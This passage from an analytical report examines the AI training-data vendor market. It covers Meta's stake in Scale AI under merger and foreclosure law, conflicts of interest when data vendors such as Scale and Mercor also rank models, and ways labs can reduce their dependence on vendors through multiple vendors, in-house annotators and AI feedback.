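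The benefit is less certain than that comparison suggests. The European Commission (2008) points out that a supply contract with volume discounts may remove the double markup without a merger. Meta had bought from Scale for years before the deal, so the two companies could negotiate terms without Meta owning shares. The saving also shrinks when the input is scarce. If Google would pay $100 for an hour of a specialist's time, a merged company that uses the hour for Meta gives up that $100, so the hour still costs it $100.

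Feedback also differs from the inputs in the textbook case. A car maker buys more steel for every car, so cheaper steel lowers the cost of making one more. A lab pays for feedback before it releases a model, and the bill doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Cheaper feedback would therefore have little direct effect on prices, but the owner might buy more of it and train a better model, which would also benefit users. For the same reason, foreclosure would probably make rivals' models worse or later rather than raise subscription fees.

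The 2008 guidelines mention merger benefits besides lower prices, such as better coordination of production and stronger incentives to invest. A vendor might build a costly team of specialists if it could trust its owner to keep buying. Under EU rules, companies must show that such benefits reach consumers, depend on the merger and can be verified by outsiders. Meta would have trouble showing the first two, given reports that its own researchers preferred data from Mercor and Surge.

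### Scale under the test

Scale was an important vendor, but labs had alternatives. In 2024 Scale earned about 37 percent of the combined revenue of Surge, Scale, Turing and Mercor, which was about $2.38 billion. Its share of all purchases was lower, because other vendors also served labs. The US agencies generally infer monopoly power from a share above 50 percent, although they may object to a deal below that level when customers depend heavily on the product.

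The other US factors give more cause for concern. Human feedback was an important input for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, which all competed with Meta and mattered greatly to competition in AI. But Scale could do little harm by cutting off a rival that could buy a good substitute, so its ability to foreclose rivals depended on how quickly other vendors could take over its work.

Rival labs seem to have found other suppliers. Mercor grew rapidly after Meta's deal with Scale, and The Next Web reported that Surge was raising money at a valuation of nearly $25 billion. Annotators left idle at Scale could also register with these vendors. Growth at other vendors doesn't prove that every lab got what it needed, since overall growth could hide a shortage in one specialty. But it is strong evidence that rivals were not shut out of the whole market for long.

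The events also fit foreclosure poorly. In foreclosure, a supplier usually turns away its owner's rivals, but these rivals left by choice, and Scale publicly said it wanted to keep them. Scale's loss of customers and later layoffs suggest that the deal hurt Scale more visibly than it hurt any competing lab.

The risk would be greater, and the acquisition might fail the test, if a lab bought voting control of a vendor that had recruited most of the available experts in some field, such as radiologists who can write rubrics. That vendor could supply 10 percent of all feedback but 80 percent of the feedback in that field. US agencies sometimes define a market around the particular input at issue, so they could examine radiologists' feedback separately. The owner could also restrict rivals' access only in that field and keep serving them in others. The European Commission regards targeted restrictions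 as especially tempting because the supplier loses fewer sales and does less damage to its reputation.

The owner might accept an immediate loss in such a case. The EU draft includes "dynamic incentives", where a company forecloses rivals to weaken them over several years, for example by discouraging their investment. A lab that expected its lead in medical AI to bring in more users and more data could gain from delaying a competitor, even if the refusal lost money in the first year.

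### When rivals leave out of fear

Rivals can suffer even if the owner never refuses to supply them. If they stop using their preferred vendor because a competitor might learn their plans, they have to buy from one they consider worse or more expensive. The US Department of Justice warns that companies may avoid a merged supplier for fear that it will use their information against them, and may become weaker competitors as a result. The European Commission similarly wrote in 2008 that a merged company's access to its rivals' sensitive information could discourage them from entering or expanding in a market.

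This theory fits the departures from Scale better than refusal does, given the fears Verdict reported among customers. If Google had to pay 10 percent more for equally good work, the added cost on $200 million of annual spending would be $20 million a year. Meta would not have needed to do anything to cause this increase, and Scale's promises would not have prevented it unless Google believed them.

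The true figure could be much higher or lower than $20 million. Customers apparently got better work for Surge's higher prices, so those prices don't measure harm. OpenAI's dissatisfaction with Scale's expertise suggests that some departing customers gained by moving. The effect would also depend on a company's size. An extra $20 million would hardly affect Google, but a startup that had to pay 10 percent more might buy less feedback.

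Fear of being cut off might also have changed how labs buy feedback data. The Department of Justice notes that companies sometimes adopt expensive strategies to reduce their dependence on a supplier that a rival controls. A lab that builds its own annotation team or divides small orders among several vendors may be trying to reduce its dependence, but it may equally want better data or independent judgments. Nobody can tell how much of this spending the Meta deal caused without the labs' own records.

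### What regulators have done

A purchase of a non-voting minority stake is less likely to come before a regulator, because US law requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares in advance but generally not purchases of non-voting shares. Authorities can still challenge such a purchase under the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, which covers the acquisition of any part of a company's stock if it may substantially lessen competition. The 2023 guidelines also have a separate section on minority owners that can influence a company, that lose a reason to compete with it or that gain access to its sensitive information. In Meta's case, the relevant concerns are influence and access, because Wang has a seat on Scale's board.

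EU merger control applies to deals that give the buyer control. A 2014 White Paper proposed letting the Commission review minority stakes without control, but the proposal did not become law, as legalblog.ie's *Guidelines on Mergers [EU]* recounts. Mondaq's *A new playbook for EU merger control* notes that the 2026 draft explicitly covers such stakes, which can align companies' financial interests or let them share sensitive information. The change affects how the Commission assesses mergers it can already review, but does not by itself bring a purchase like Meta's under review.

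When Meta bought its stake, Axios wrote that regulators might object even though Meta was not buying the whole company. Regulators did not undo the deal, and Meta still held its stake in December 2026.

In January 2025, five months before the Scale deal, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The staff warned that such partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineering talent, make it costly for AI developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The concerns about access and information also apply to the Scale deal, although the report did not examine data vendors and covered suppliers investing in their customers, whereas Meta was a customer investing in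 its supplier.

The Scale deal is one of several in which a large technology company hired a startup's leaders without buying the whole startup. Axios compares it with Microsoft's deal with Inflection, whose chief executive and other staff moved to Microsoft, and with Google's similar deal with Character.AI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that hiring Inflection's team could count as a merger, then cleared the deal. Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC would examine whether companies were using such hiring deals to avoid review. His statement was about enforcement priorities and does not settle whether hiring a founder and buying non-voting shares is lawful in any particular case.

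### Merger remedies

An authority that finds a problem does not have to block the whole deal. In the EU, the merging companies may propose changes that preserve competition, and the Commission may prohibit the merger if the changes are inadequate (European Commission, 2026). The Brussels Times reports that the Commission approved more than 99 percent of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, and 95 percent without conditions, so roughly 4 percent went through with remedies. In the United States, Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect* predicted in 2025 that the new leadership would be more open to remedies. Federal enforcers reached a number of merger settlements in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* (2026).

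The most direct remedy for a minority stake is to reduce it or limit the rights attached to it. When the investment company Prosus bought Just Eat Takeaway, it also held shares in the rival food-delivery company Delivery Hero. The Commission required Prosus to reduce that holding and accept limits on its voting and information rights, according to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*. Meta's shares in Scale already lack votes, so a comparable remedy would focus on the board seat, the information Meta receives as a shareholder and the size of the stake.

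Another option is a promise to keep supplying rivals on fair terms. Microsoft won EU approval for the Activision purchase partly by offering ten-year licenses that let people stream Activision's games on competing cloud services. For long-term promises like this, the Commission often requires both an independent trustee to monitor compliance and a fast arbitration procedure that competitors can use themselves.

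A promise to supply annotators would be much harder to enforce than a game license. The European Commission gives little weight to contracts as a safeguard unless they cover every practical way of restricting access, the customer can observe a violation and prove it in court, and the court can correct it in time. A feedback contract could specify prices and delivery dates, but it could hardly specify how carefully each annotator must work, and the example of accuracy falling from 90 to 87 percent shows how much data a lab would need just to notice a decline. A six-week project would be over before most courts held a hearing, and even fast arbitration would probably help only with later projects.

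US authorities are similarly skeptical of promises that conflict with a company's incentives. This skepticism favors remedies that change the incentives, such as selling the stake, over rules that a vendor has a financial reason to evade. But if the main harm comes from rivals' fear of disclosure, selling the stake may not bring them back at once, because the vendor's former chief executive would still work for a competitor.

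### What a forced switch costs in training

A lab that has to replace a vendor must first wait for the new one to recruit or reassign annotators. The new vendor's data may then take another four or five weeks to improve the model visibly, as in Lambert's example. If a vendor suddenly refused to supply a lab, the lab could therefore go without useful new comparisons for more than a month, and old comparisons would fill only part of the gap.

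The new annotators also have to learn the lab's standards. The lab can share its written guidelines immediately, but annotators learn much of the job from corrections and from answers to questions the guidelines do not cover. A new team has not seen those answers and may settle the same cases differently, in which case its early batches will contain more errors. If the lab discarded the first of six equal batches from a $500,000 contract, it would waste about $83,000. The lab can avoid some of this loss if annotators who worked on the project have also registered with the new vendor.

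Scores from the two vendors may not be comparable. In the earlier example, vendor effects had a standard deviation of 0.20, so two vendors' average scores for the same answers would typically differ by about 0.28. If the old vendor's annotators gave last month's model 3.0 and the new vendor's annotators give this month's model 3.2, the lab can't tell whether the model has improved or the new annotators score more generously.

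If the lab has kept the old answers and their scores, it can correct for this by having the new annotators score the same answers and subtracting the average difference. With the individual variation assumed earlier, about 3,200 old and 3,200 new judgments would measure the difference to within 0.05. The new judgments would cost $320,000 at $100 each, the top price reported for Scale's annotations. One correction may not be enough, because the new vendor's annotators could be stricter about medical advice but more lenient about humor. The lab would then need a separate measurement for each kind of question.

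Changing vendors also complicates reward model training. If a lab trains a reward model on comparisons from both vendors, the scores will blend their standards. If it uses only the new data, it starts with fewer comparisons. A lab that planned the change could run both vendors side by side for a few weeks and look for disagreements before relying on the new one. OpenAI had time for this because it left Scale gradually, but a lab whose vendor cut it off mid-project would not.

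The difficulty of switching vendors affects the legal test because a substitute that takes two months to become useful protects a rival less than one that works immediately. It also gives a vendor some power over a customer just before a model's release, when a delay would hurt most. But the figures rest on assumptions and on one practitioner's account of a small contract, and public evidence about large orders is scarce. The labs that left Scale are in the best position to measure how much switching set them back, since they would know how much of the new vendors' early data they threw away and whether any model came out late.

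## Conflicts of interest when a vendor also tests models or has customers as investors

Scale and Mercor both sell training data and publish rankings of the models that labs train on such data. Both also have customers among their shareholders. These arrangements create conflicts of interest, even without any misconduct, because they give the vendors a financial reason to favor some companies over others that rely on them for fair measurement or equal service.

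### Vendors that rank models

In May 2024, Scale AI's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL) launched leaderboards that ranked models on coding, mathematics, following instructions and multilingual ability. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (Scale AI, 2024) calls the company a "third-party model evaluator", although it supplied training data to some of the labs whose models it ranked. OpenAI, one of those customers, took first place in three of the four rankings and Anthropic in the other, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024). OpenAI had some of the strongest models at the time, so its success is not evidence of favoritism.

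In January 2025, Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions. The next month, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, chose Scale as the first outside company authorized to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* noted that Scale's main business was training data. Scale and the institute planned to write the tests together. Testing was voluntary, and Scale said that developers could choose whether to share their results with the government, so they could withhold poor ones.

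Scale continued this kind of work after Meta bought 49 percent of the company in June 2025, announcing an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute that October (Scale AI, 2025). Government testers, unlike Scale, have no training data to sell. In May 2026, the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed new agreements with developers that let the government evaluate models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

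Mercor publishes a family of tests called the AI Productivity Index (APEX). One of them, APEX-Agents, gives models 480 tasks in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Each task belongs to a simulated project with its own documents and spreadsheets. Experts write a rubric for each task, and a language model grades the work against it. Mercor's rankings page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, also advertises training data made by the same network of experts.

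### How a ranking could mislead

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent only if evaluators can use their own judgment and report their findings without undue influence from the developer. It also requires that they have enough resources to run and repeat the tests. A large vendor has the resources, but it may earn much more from selling data to a lab than from testing the lab's models, which would give it a reason to avoid embarrassing the lab.

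Test questions could also reach training data unintentionally. An expert who writes a question for a vendor's test might later write a similar one for a lab's training set. A lab can also find test prompts in its service logs after the vendor has tested its models. A model trained on this material would score higher than its general ability warrants.

Even if no question leaks, annotators may prefer answers like the ones they taught a model to write. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) simulated this with two vendors, using GPT-4o as one vendor's annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the other's. Each vendor wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set. Both vendors then compared the two trained models' answers to 805 new prompts.

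GPT-4o chose the model trained on its own answers in 50.7 percent of comparisons, while Claude chose that model in 39.1 percent. Changing the judge moved each model's score by about 44 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, at a time when developers were publicly boasting about leads of 5 to 20 points. The effect would probably be smaller with human annotators, because a vendor's annotators differ from one another, while a single model judges more consistently. Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in the SEAL rankings.

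Scale's later ranking, SEAL Showdown, may be more exposed to this bias. It relies on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). If some of those contributors also produce training data, their votes may favor models trained on their judgments.

Lenient grading of a large customer's model could be hard to notice because the leading models' scores are so close. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5 by 67.9 to 67.4 percent in corporate law on APEX-Agents. Each profession has 160 tasks, so raising the grade on one task from zero to full marks would add about 0.6 points to a model's score and could reverse their order.

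An evaluator could also help a customer without changing any grades. When Mercor's engineers prepared a small Qwen model for training, they fixed faults in the software it used to handle files. One tool had returned nothing even when it worked. These and other changes raised the untrained model's average score from 22.74 to 28.69 percent, according to Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026). A vendor that made such fixes only for an important customer's model could give it a lead of several points. There is no sign that Mercor has done this in its rankings.

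### Safeguards and the evidence so far

Scale keeps the SEAL prompts private. By default, it ranks a developer's model only if none of that developer's earlier models was tested on those prompts, which limits what a lab can learn from its logs. In exceptional cases Scale includes a later model, but grays out the entry and warns that the lab may have seen the prompts. In 2024 it also said it planned to have trusted outside organizations review its work. These rules do little about annotators who prefer a familiar style, and private prompts make it hard for outsiders to look for bias.

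Mercor has been more open with APEX-Agents. It has published the 480 tasks with their rubrics and reference answers, so outsiders can check the grading. Its terms of use forbid training on them, but Mercor has to rely on developers to comply. Mercor also contradicts itself on the leaderboard page, where it describes the entire dataset as open but later says that the full task set stays private to prevent training on it.

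Mercor also sells data designed to resemble the APEX-Agents test. Its *Off-the-shelf data* offers 2,620 APEX-Agents tasks, more than five for every task in the test. It also lists datasets named after other organizations' tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale helped create. A dataset named after a test does not necessarily contain that test's questions. Mercor states that the APEX-Agents tasks in its September training experiment had "the same shape" as the test but shared none of its prompts or simulated projects.

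Buying Mercor's data can move a model up Mercor's APEX-Agents ranking. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 Mercor tasks nearly doubled an open model's APEX-Agents score and tripled its success rate in corporate law. The startup Applied Compute then trained the open model GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trained model placed fourth overall, up from 17th, and first in corporate law.

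This is the clearest documented case of a vendor's data improving a model's place in the vendor's own ranking, and Mercor published the result to promote the data. It isn't evidence of cheating, because the model may have become better at legal work. Later experiments on Qwen models support that interpretation. The models kept most of their gains when Mercor replaced the software they used for the tasks, and they also improved on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a science test, did not change significantly in either set of experiments, but those tests ask exam questions and might not detect an improvement in office work. A better check would be another organization's test of legal or banking tasks.

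Nobody has shown publicly that Scale or Mercor gave test questions to a customer or changed a ranking to please a customer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked third in consulting on Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark in September 2026, although Meta had suspended its work with Mercor that spring. This is only slight evidence against favoritism, because the model might have ranked higher if the work had continued, or might have benefited from data that Meta had bought earlier.

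### Customers that own shares

Scale raised $1 billion in May 2024 at a valuation of about $14 billion. Its new investors included Meta and Amazon. Nvidia also took part, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Weighs Investment in Round Valuing Mercor at $20 Billion*, which cites The Information. All three develop AI models, and Meta and Nvidia have bought data from Scale. The whole round was worth about 7 percent of the company, so each of the three bought less than that.

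Scale published its first rankings the same month. None of these investors' own models came first in any category, though Amazon had also invested in Anthropic, whose model came first in at least one.

Nvidia now owns part of Mercor too. Foody lists it as an investor in the $750 million round of November 2026, along with the software companies Salesforce and Zoom. He also lists General Catalyst, Benchmark, Sapphire Ventures, Felicis, StepStone Group, Glade Brook Capital, XTX Ventures, G Squared, Fundomo and funds run by Apollo affiliates. He does not name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, but his list may be incomplete.

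Nvidia was already a large customer of Mercor. PYMNTS reports that Nvidia paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter of 2026 for data to develop its open Nemotron models. Nvidia also buys from Scale and Turing.

A stake of this size gives Nvidia a share of Mercor's growth but little power over its decisions. The whole round was worth 3.75 percent of Mercor. The three founders each hold about 21 percent, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). If votes are proportional to shares, the founders together can outvote everyone else. Investors often negotiate the right to see financial reports, which might show how fast a vendor's sales are growing, but that right would not normally cover other customers' prompts or rubrics. Mercor has not published the terms of Nvidia's investment.

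Nvidia probably has more influence as a buyer than as an investor. At a 30 percent margin, orders worth $30 million a quarter would bring Mercor $9 million in gross profit, which it would lose if Nvidia took its business elsewhere. Mercor might also want Nvidia to invest again, which would give it a second reason to keep Nvidia happy if it ranks Nemotron.

Google's behavior suggests that labs don't regard a rival's small stake in a vendor as a serious threat. After Meta invested in Scale in 2024, Google still set aside more money for human-annotated data in 2025, and it planned to leave Scale only when Meta bought 49 percent of the company. But a small stake can become a large one, as Meta's did within about a year.

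Readers of a ranking could judge these conflicts more easily if vendors disclosed them. Bansal and Maini propose a "Financial Incentive Statement", in which an evaluator would declare its conflicts. A statement from Scale or Mercor could list the vendor's sales of training data to each ranked developer and any shares those developers own in the vendor.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Disclosure does not remove the incentive to please a customer. The best evidence on the effect of changing that incentive comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants for two years.

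The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and randomly assigned an auditor to each of them. A central fund paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, about $900. Plants in the other group reported paying about 24,000 rupees, apparently too little to cover proper measurements. Under the new system, independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

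Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, while independent checks found that 59 percent did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from selecting better auditors.

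Emissions from plants in the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants made large cuts. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 percent and reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software to choose the auditors.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from random assignment or central payment alone, because the researchers introduced them together with higher pay and repeat measurements. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

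### What carries over to testing AI models

The experiment supports the general point that evaluators report more honestly when their income does not depend on the company they evaluate. AI evaluators face similar pressure even if they sell no data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that evaluators need developers' cooperation to get access to future models, so they may soften their criticism. Possible remedies include paying evaluators through insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. The paper does not recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence on which would work best.

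Repeating a vendor's tests would solve only part of the problem for AI. A second evaluator could rerun a fifth of them and catch false scores, as the engineering colleges caught false readings in Gujarat. But the auditors there measured specified pollutants against legal limits, while a vendor often writes the test itself. If the questions favor models trained on the vendor's data, a second evaluator using the same questions would get the same biased result.

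Gujarat's regulator could also fine plants, close them or cut off their electricity, so the plants had a reason to pollute less once the audits became accurate. An AI developer that takes a voluntary test and keeps the result private faces no such pressure.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms working in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organizations dedicated to safety testing of the most advanced models employ only a few hundred people full time. Data vendors could supply more experts, but a vendor assigned to test a lab's model would have a conflict of interest if it also sold training data to that lab. Excluding vendors with such conflicts might leave few large ones, because the leading labs buy from many of the same companies.

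## How labs can depend less on a few vendors

Labs can reduce their dependence on a few vendors without waiting for an authority to impose merger remedies. They can divide their orders among more vendors, hire annotators directly, use models to make the judgments, or train on tasks that a program can check. All of these cost money, and most reduce one kind of dependence while increasing another.

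### Buying from several vendors

Splitting an order among several vendors protects a lab if one fails and, as the variance formula shows, reduces the error from any single vendor's habits. But vendors' standards differ, which complicates switching vendors and can also distort rankings when a lab uses several at once. Suppose answer X deserves a score of 3.0 and answer Y deserves 3.1. If one vendor's annotators judge X and score it 0.2 too high, while another's judge Y and score it 0.1 too low, the lab receives 3.2 for X and 3.0 for Y and wrongly ranks X above Y.

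A lab can find such differences by sending a small set of identical items to every vendor:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts and answers that resemble the rest of the project.
2. Mix them into each vendor's ordinary work, so that the vendor cannot give them to its best people, and have several annotators at each vendor score every item.
3. Average each vendor's scores on the common items and subtract the average across all vendors. The result estimates how generous or strict that vendor is compared with the others.
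4. Subtract this estimate from the vendor's scores on its other items.
5. Repeat the process with new items in later batches, because a vendor's workforce changes.

In the example, the first vendor scores 0.15 above the two vendors' average and the second 0.15 below it. The corrected scores are 3.05 for X and 3.15 for Y, which puts them in the right order. Both are still 0.05 too high because the procedure compares vendors only with one another. The lab needs items with known answers to remove an error that all the vendors share, but *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference data lacks such a ground truth.

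With the individual variation assumed earlier, 1,000 common judgments per vendor would let a lab measure the difference between two vendors to within about 0.09, compared with the typical difference of 0.28. The cost is moderate, since these judgments would make up 5 percent of an order of 20,000 from each vendor.

An annotator's general generosity doesn't affect pairwise comparisons because it raises both answers' scores equally, so the lab has to check whether each vendor's annotators prefer certain kinds of answer. If one vendor's annotators choose the longer answer in 60 percent of the pairs that both vendors labeled, and another's do so in 50 percent, the lab can add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model and let its size vary by vendor.

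Ratings on a scale need a more detailed model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this one for raters who score summaries on several qualities:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here P(c) is the probability that a rater gives rating c, θ is how good the summary is, and ρ is how strict the rater is. δ is how hard it is to score well on the quality being rated, and τ_c is how hard it is to get from rating c to the next one. A lab could add a similar term for how strict the vendor is. If one vendor were stricter than another by 0.5, its odds of giving the higher of two neighboring ratings would be 0.61 times the other vendor's.

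*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related model to hate speech ratings and treats a poor fit as information about the raters or the items, rather than as a reason to adjust the model. With feedback vendors, a poor fit could show that a single correction per vendor is not enough.

*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) compared four annotation companies with Mechanical Turk by having each outline surgical instruments in the same pictures. About 20 percent of the annotated images from Mechanical Turk were spam, compared with none from the companies. The companies charged between 24.5 and 81.5 percent of what Mechanical Turk cost. The companies' internal quality checks added little, while clearer instructions helped a lot. A lab could save money by running such a comparison, although preferences, unlike outlines, often have no right answer.

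Vendors are hard to compare unless they label the same items, as Nvidia's open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* shows (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Scale AI managed the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and a company called Translated managed those for prompts in languages other than English. Scale's annotators gave more strong verdicts, while Translated's more often called an answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale might have trained its annotators to judge more decisively, but also that the multilingual prompts might have been easier, since they came from an older collection.

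The coding prompts came from that same collection, and Scale's annotators judged them decisively too, which favors the first explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because broken code may be easier to recognize than clumsy French. Nvidia could have separated the two explanations by having both vendors judge the same few hundred English prompts.

Giving every vendor the same items can mislead a lab whose vendors draw on the same people. Annotators registered with all four of a lab's vendors will give similar scores whichever company pays them, so the lab will find almost no difference between vendors. It may then mistake one group's repeated answers for agreement among four independent groups. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can also agree because they have all misunderstood a concept in the same way. To check for overlap,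 the lab could have an independent party compare the vendors' lists of workers and report only how many people they share.

Using several vendors also exposes a lab's confidential information to more companies, and the common items that all of them rate increase how much each one sees. The lab can reduce this exposure by using public prompts and answers from released models as the common items, but a vendor's biases in rating those answers may differ from its biases in rating the new model's answers.

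### Hiring annotators directly

A lab that employs its own annotators knows who they are, can train them for months and need not worry about who owns a vendor. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has relied on this approach more than its competitors, which typically use contractors from outside firms. xAI calls its annotators tutors. It added about 700 people to the team between February and September 2025 and advertised pay of $45 to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

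On September 12, 2025, xAI told at least 500 of its generalist tutors that it was laying them off. It promised to pay them until their contracts ended on November 30, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. If they had been working full time within the advertised pay range, paying them for those eleven weeks cost between $10 million and $22 million. On September 13, xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

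In early 2026 xAI recruited accountants, scientists and comedians, but by June it had paused this hiring. Days later it put an engineer from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in charge of its human data team, which still included hundreds of experts, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports.

xAI's experience suggests that a lab's needs can change faster than its workforce. When a lab buys from a vendor, the vendor's contractors bear much of that risk, as Mercor's did when it canceled the Musen project. An in-house team may also be narrower than a vendor's pool, since one employer recruits and trains everyone. The team will develop leanings of its own, but rival labs won't share them.

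Nvidia uses both an internal data team and outside vendors, and several Mercor employees spend almost all their time on Nvidia's work, according to 董 in *英伟达拟入股AI数据供应商Mercor，后者估值达200亿美元*. A small internal team can write guidelines, check deliveries and handle the most secret projects, while vendors find rare specialists. At the Chinese lab DeepSeek, researchers can label data themselves while they wait for computing time, according to people who spoke to 黄小艺 and 王兆洋. That keeps secrets inside the company, but the model learns from engineers' tastes. Few labs also have staff who can judge a tax return or an X-ray.

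### Replacing annotators with AI feedback

AI feedback greatly reduces the number of human judgments a lab has to buy. In Constitutional AI, an early example that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers using a short list of principles written by Anthropic's staff. A model then replaced human annotators in choosing the less harmful of two answers, and Anthropic trained a reward model partly on these choices. Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness.

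In 2026, models apply rubrics that experts wrote, produce most example answers and make many of the comparisons. 董 reports that someone who worked on Nvidia's Nemotron models said the company relied heavily on AI-generated data. But Nvidia is also a large customer of Mercor, so it still needs human work.

An AI judge can pass on a vendor's biases to labs that never hired the vendor. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices gives the longer answer a score about 0.41 higher. If a lab uses that reward model as a judge and records only which answer scores higher, the longer one wins every time. The resulting labels no longer show that the annotators' preference was weak. A language model trained with such a reward model can develop the same bias.

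The same judge may also have shaped the test that a lab uses to check for bias. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 decided the right answers to some difficult chat prompts in RewardBench, a test of reward models. This favored reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 also tended to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

Comparing AI judges with people requires more than an overall rate of agreement. Two judges may each match human choices 90 percent of the time, but one's mistakes might be scattered across topics while the other's are almost all on medical questions. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits its model separately to human and AI raters, so researchers can compare how each group ranks particular summaries and how much raters within each group differ in strictness. This comparison shows where the groups differ, but researchers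 need independent evidence to determine which is right.

AI feedback can also make a lab dependent on a new supplier. A lab that uses another company's model as its judge is subject to that company's prices and rules, and the company may be a direct competitor. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms of use could limit the commercial use of datasets labeled by GPT-4. A lab can avoid this by running its own judge, but that judge may share the mistakes of the model being trained.

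### Asking people only about the hard cases

As a compromise, labs can let a model label the easy comparisons and pay people for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLTHF* on Anthropic's 2022 dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. They had GPT-4o label every pair of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's choice.

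The researchers kept GPT-4o's label where the reward model strongly agreed with it, and reversed the label without human review where the reward model strongly disagreed. They used human labels for the next most doubtful pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels and the confident AI labels, including each human label four times to give it more weight. They repeated this cycle several times.

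On the dialogue data, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent when humans labeled 6 percent of the pairs (about 9,700 of 161,000). On the summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent when humans labeled 7 percent. When the researchers ran five cycles on the dialogue data with a smaller judge and no human labels, accuracy stayed near 75 percent, so the human labels added information.

The researchers also trained language models on the finished labels. On dialogue, the model trained on this mixture beat the starting model in 58.1 percent of comparisons. A model trained only on human labels beat it in 55.7 percent, and one trained only on GPT-4o's labels beat it in 49.2 percent.

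These results probably exaggerate the savings, because the researchers simulated the annotator using altered human labels from the existing datasets. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25 percent of the dialogue labels and 20 percent of the summary labels). The simulated annotator therefore depended on the full set of human labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary, and it was more consistent than real people would be.

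Xu and colleagues report that models trained on the altered labels performed better, which suggests that many of the reversals corrected mistakes. But an AI judge evaluated the models, and some of the labels may have recorded a minority's real preferences before they were reversed.

A lab that used this method would buy far fewer human judgments, but each one would matter more. Any bias in a vendor's labels would affect the cases where the AI judge is unreliable, and counting each human label four times would amplify that bias. Hard cases are also more likely to need scarce experts, so a lab could cut its labeling bill by 90 percent and still depend on the only vendor that employs them.

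### Tasks that a program can check

If a program can check the result, the lab doesn't need an annotator to compare answers. In an RL environment that 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 describe, a boss writes only that he wants to meet someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to search his messages and calendar to work out who he means and when both are free, then book the trip. The vendor builds imitation email, calendar and booking systems that change when the model acts and reset before the next attempt.

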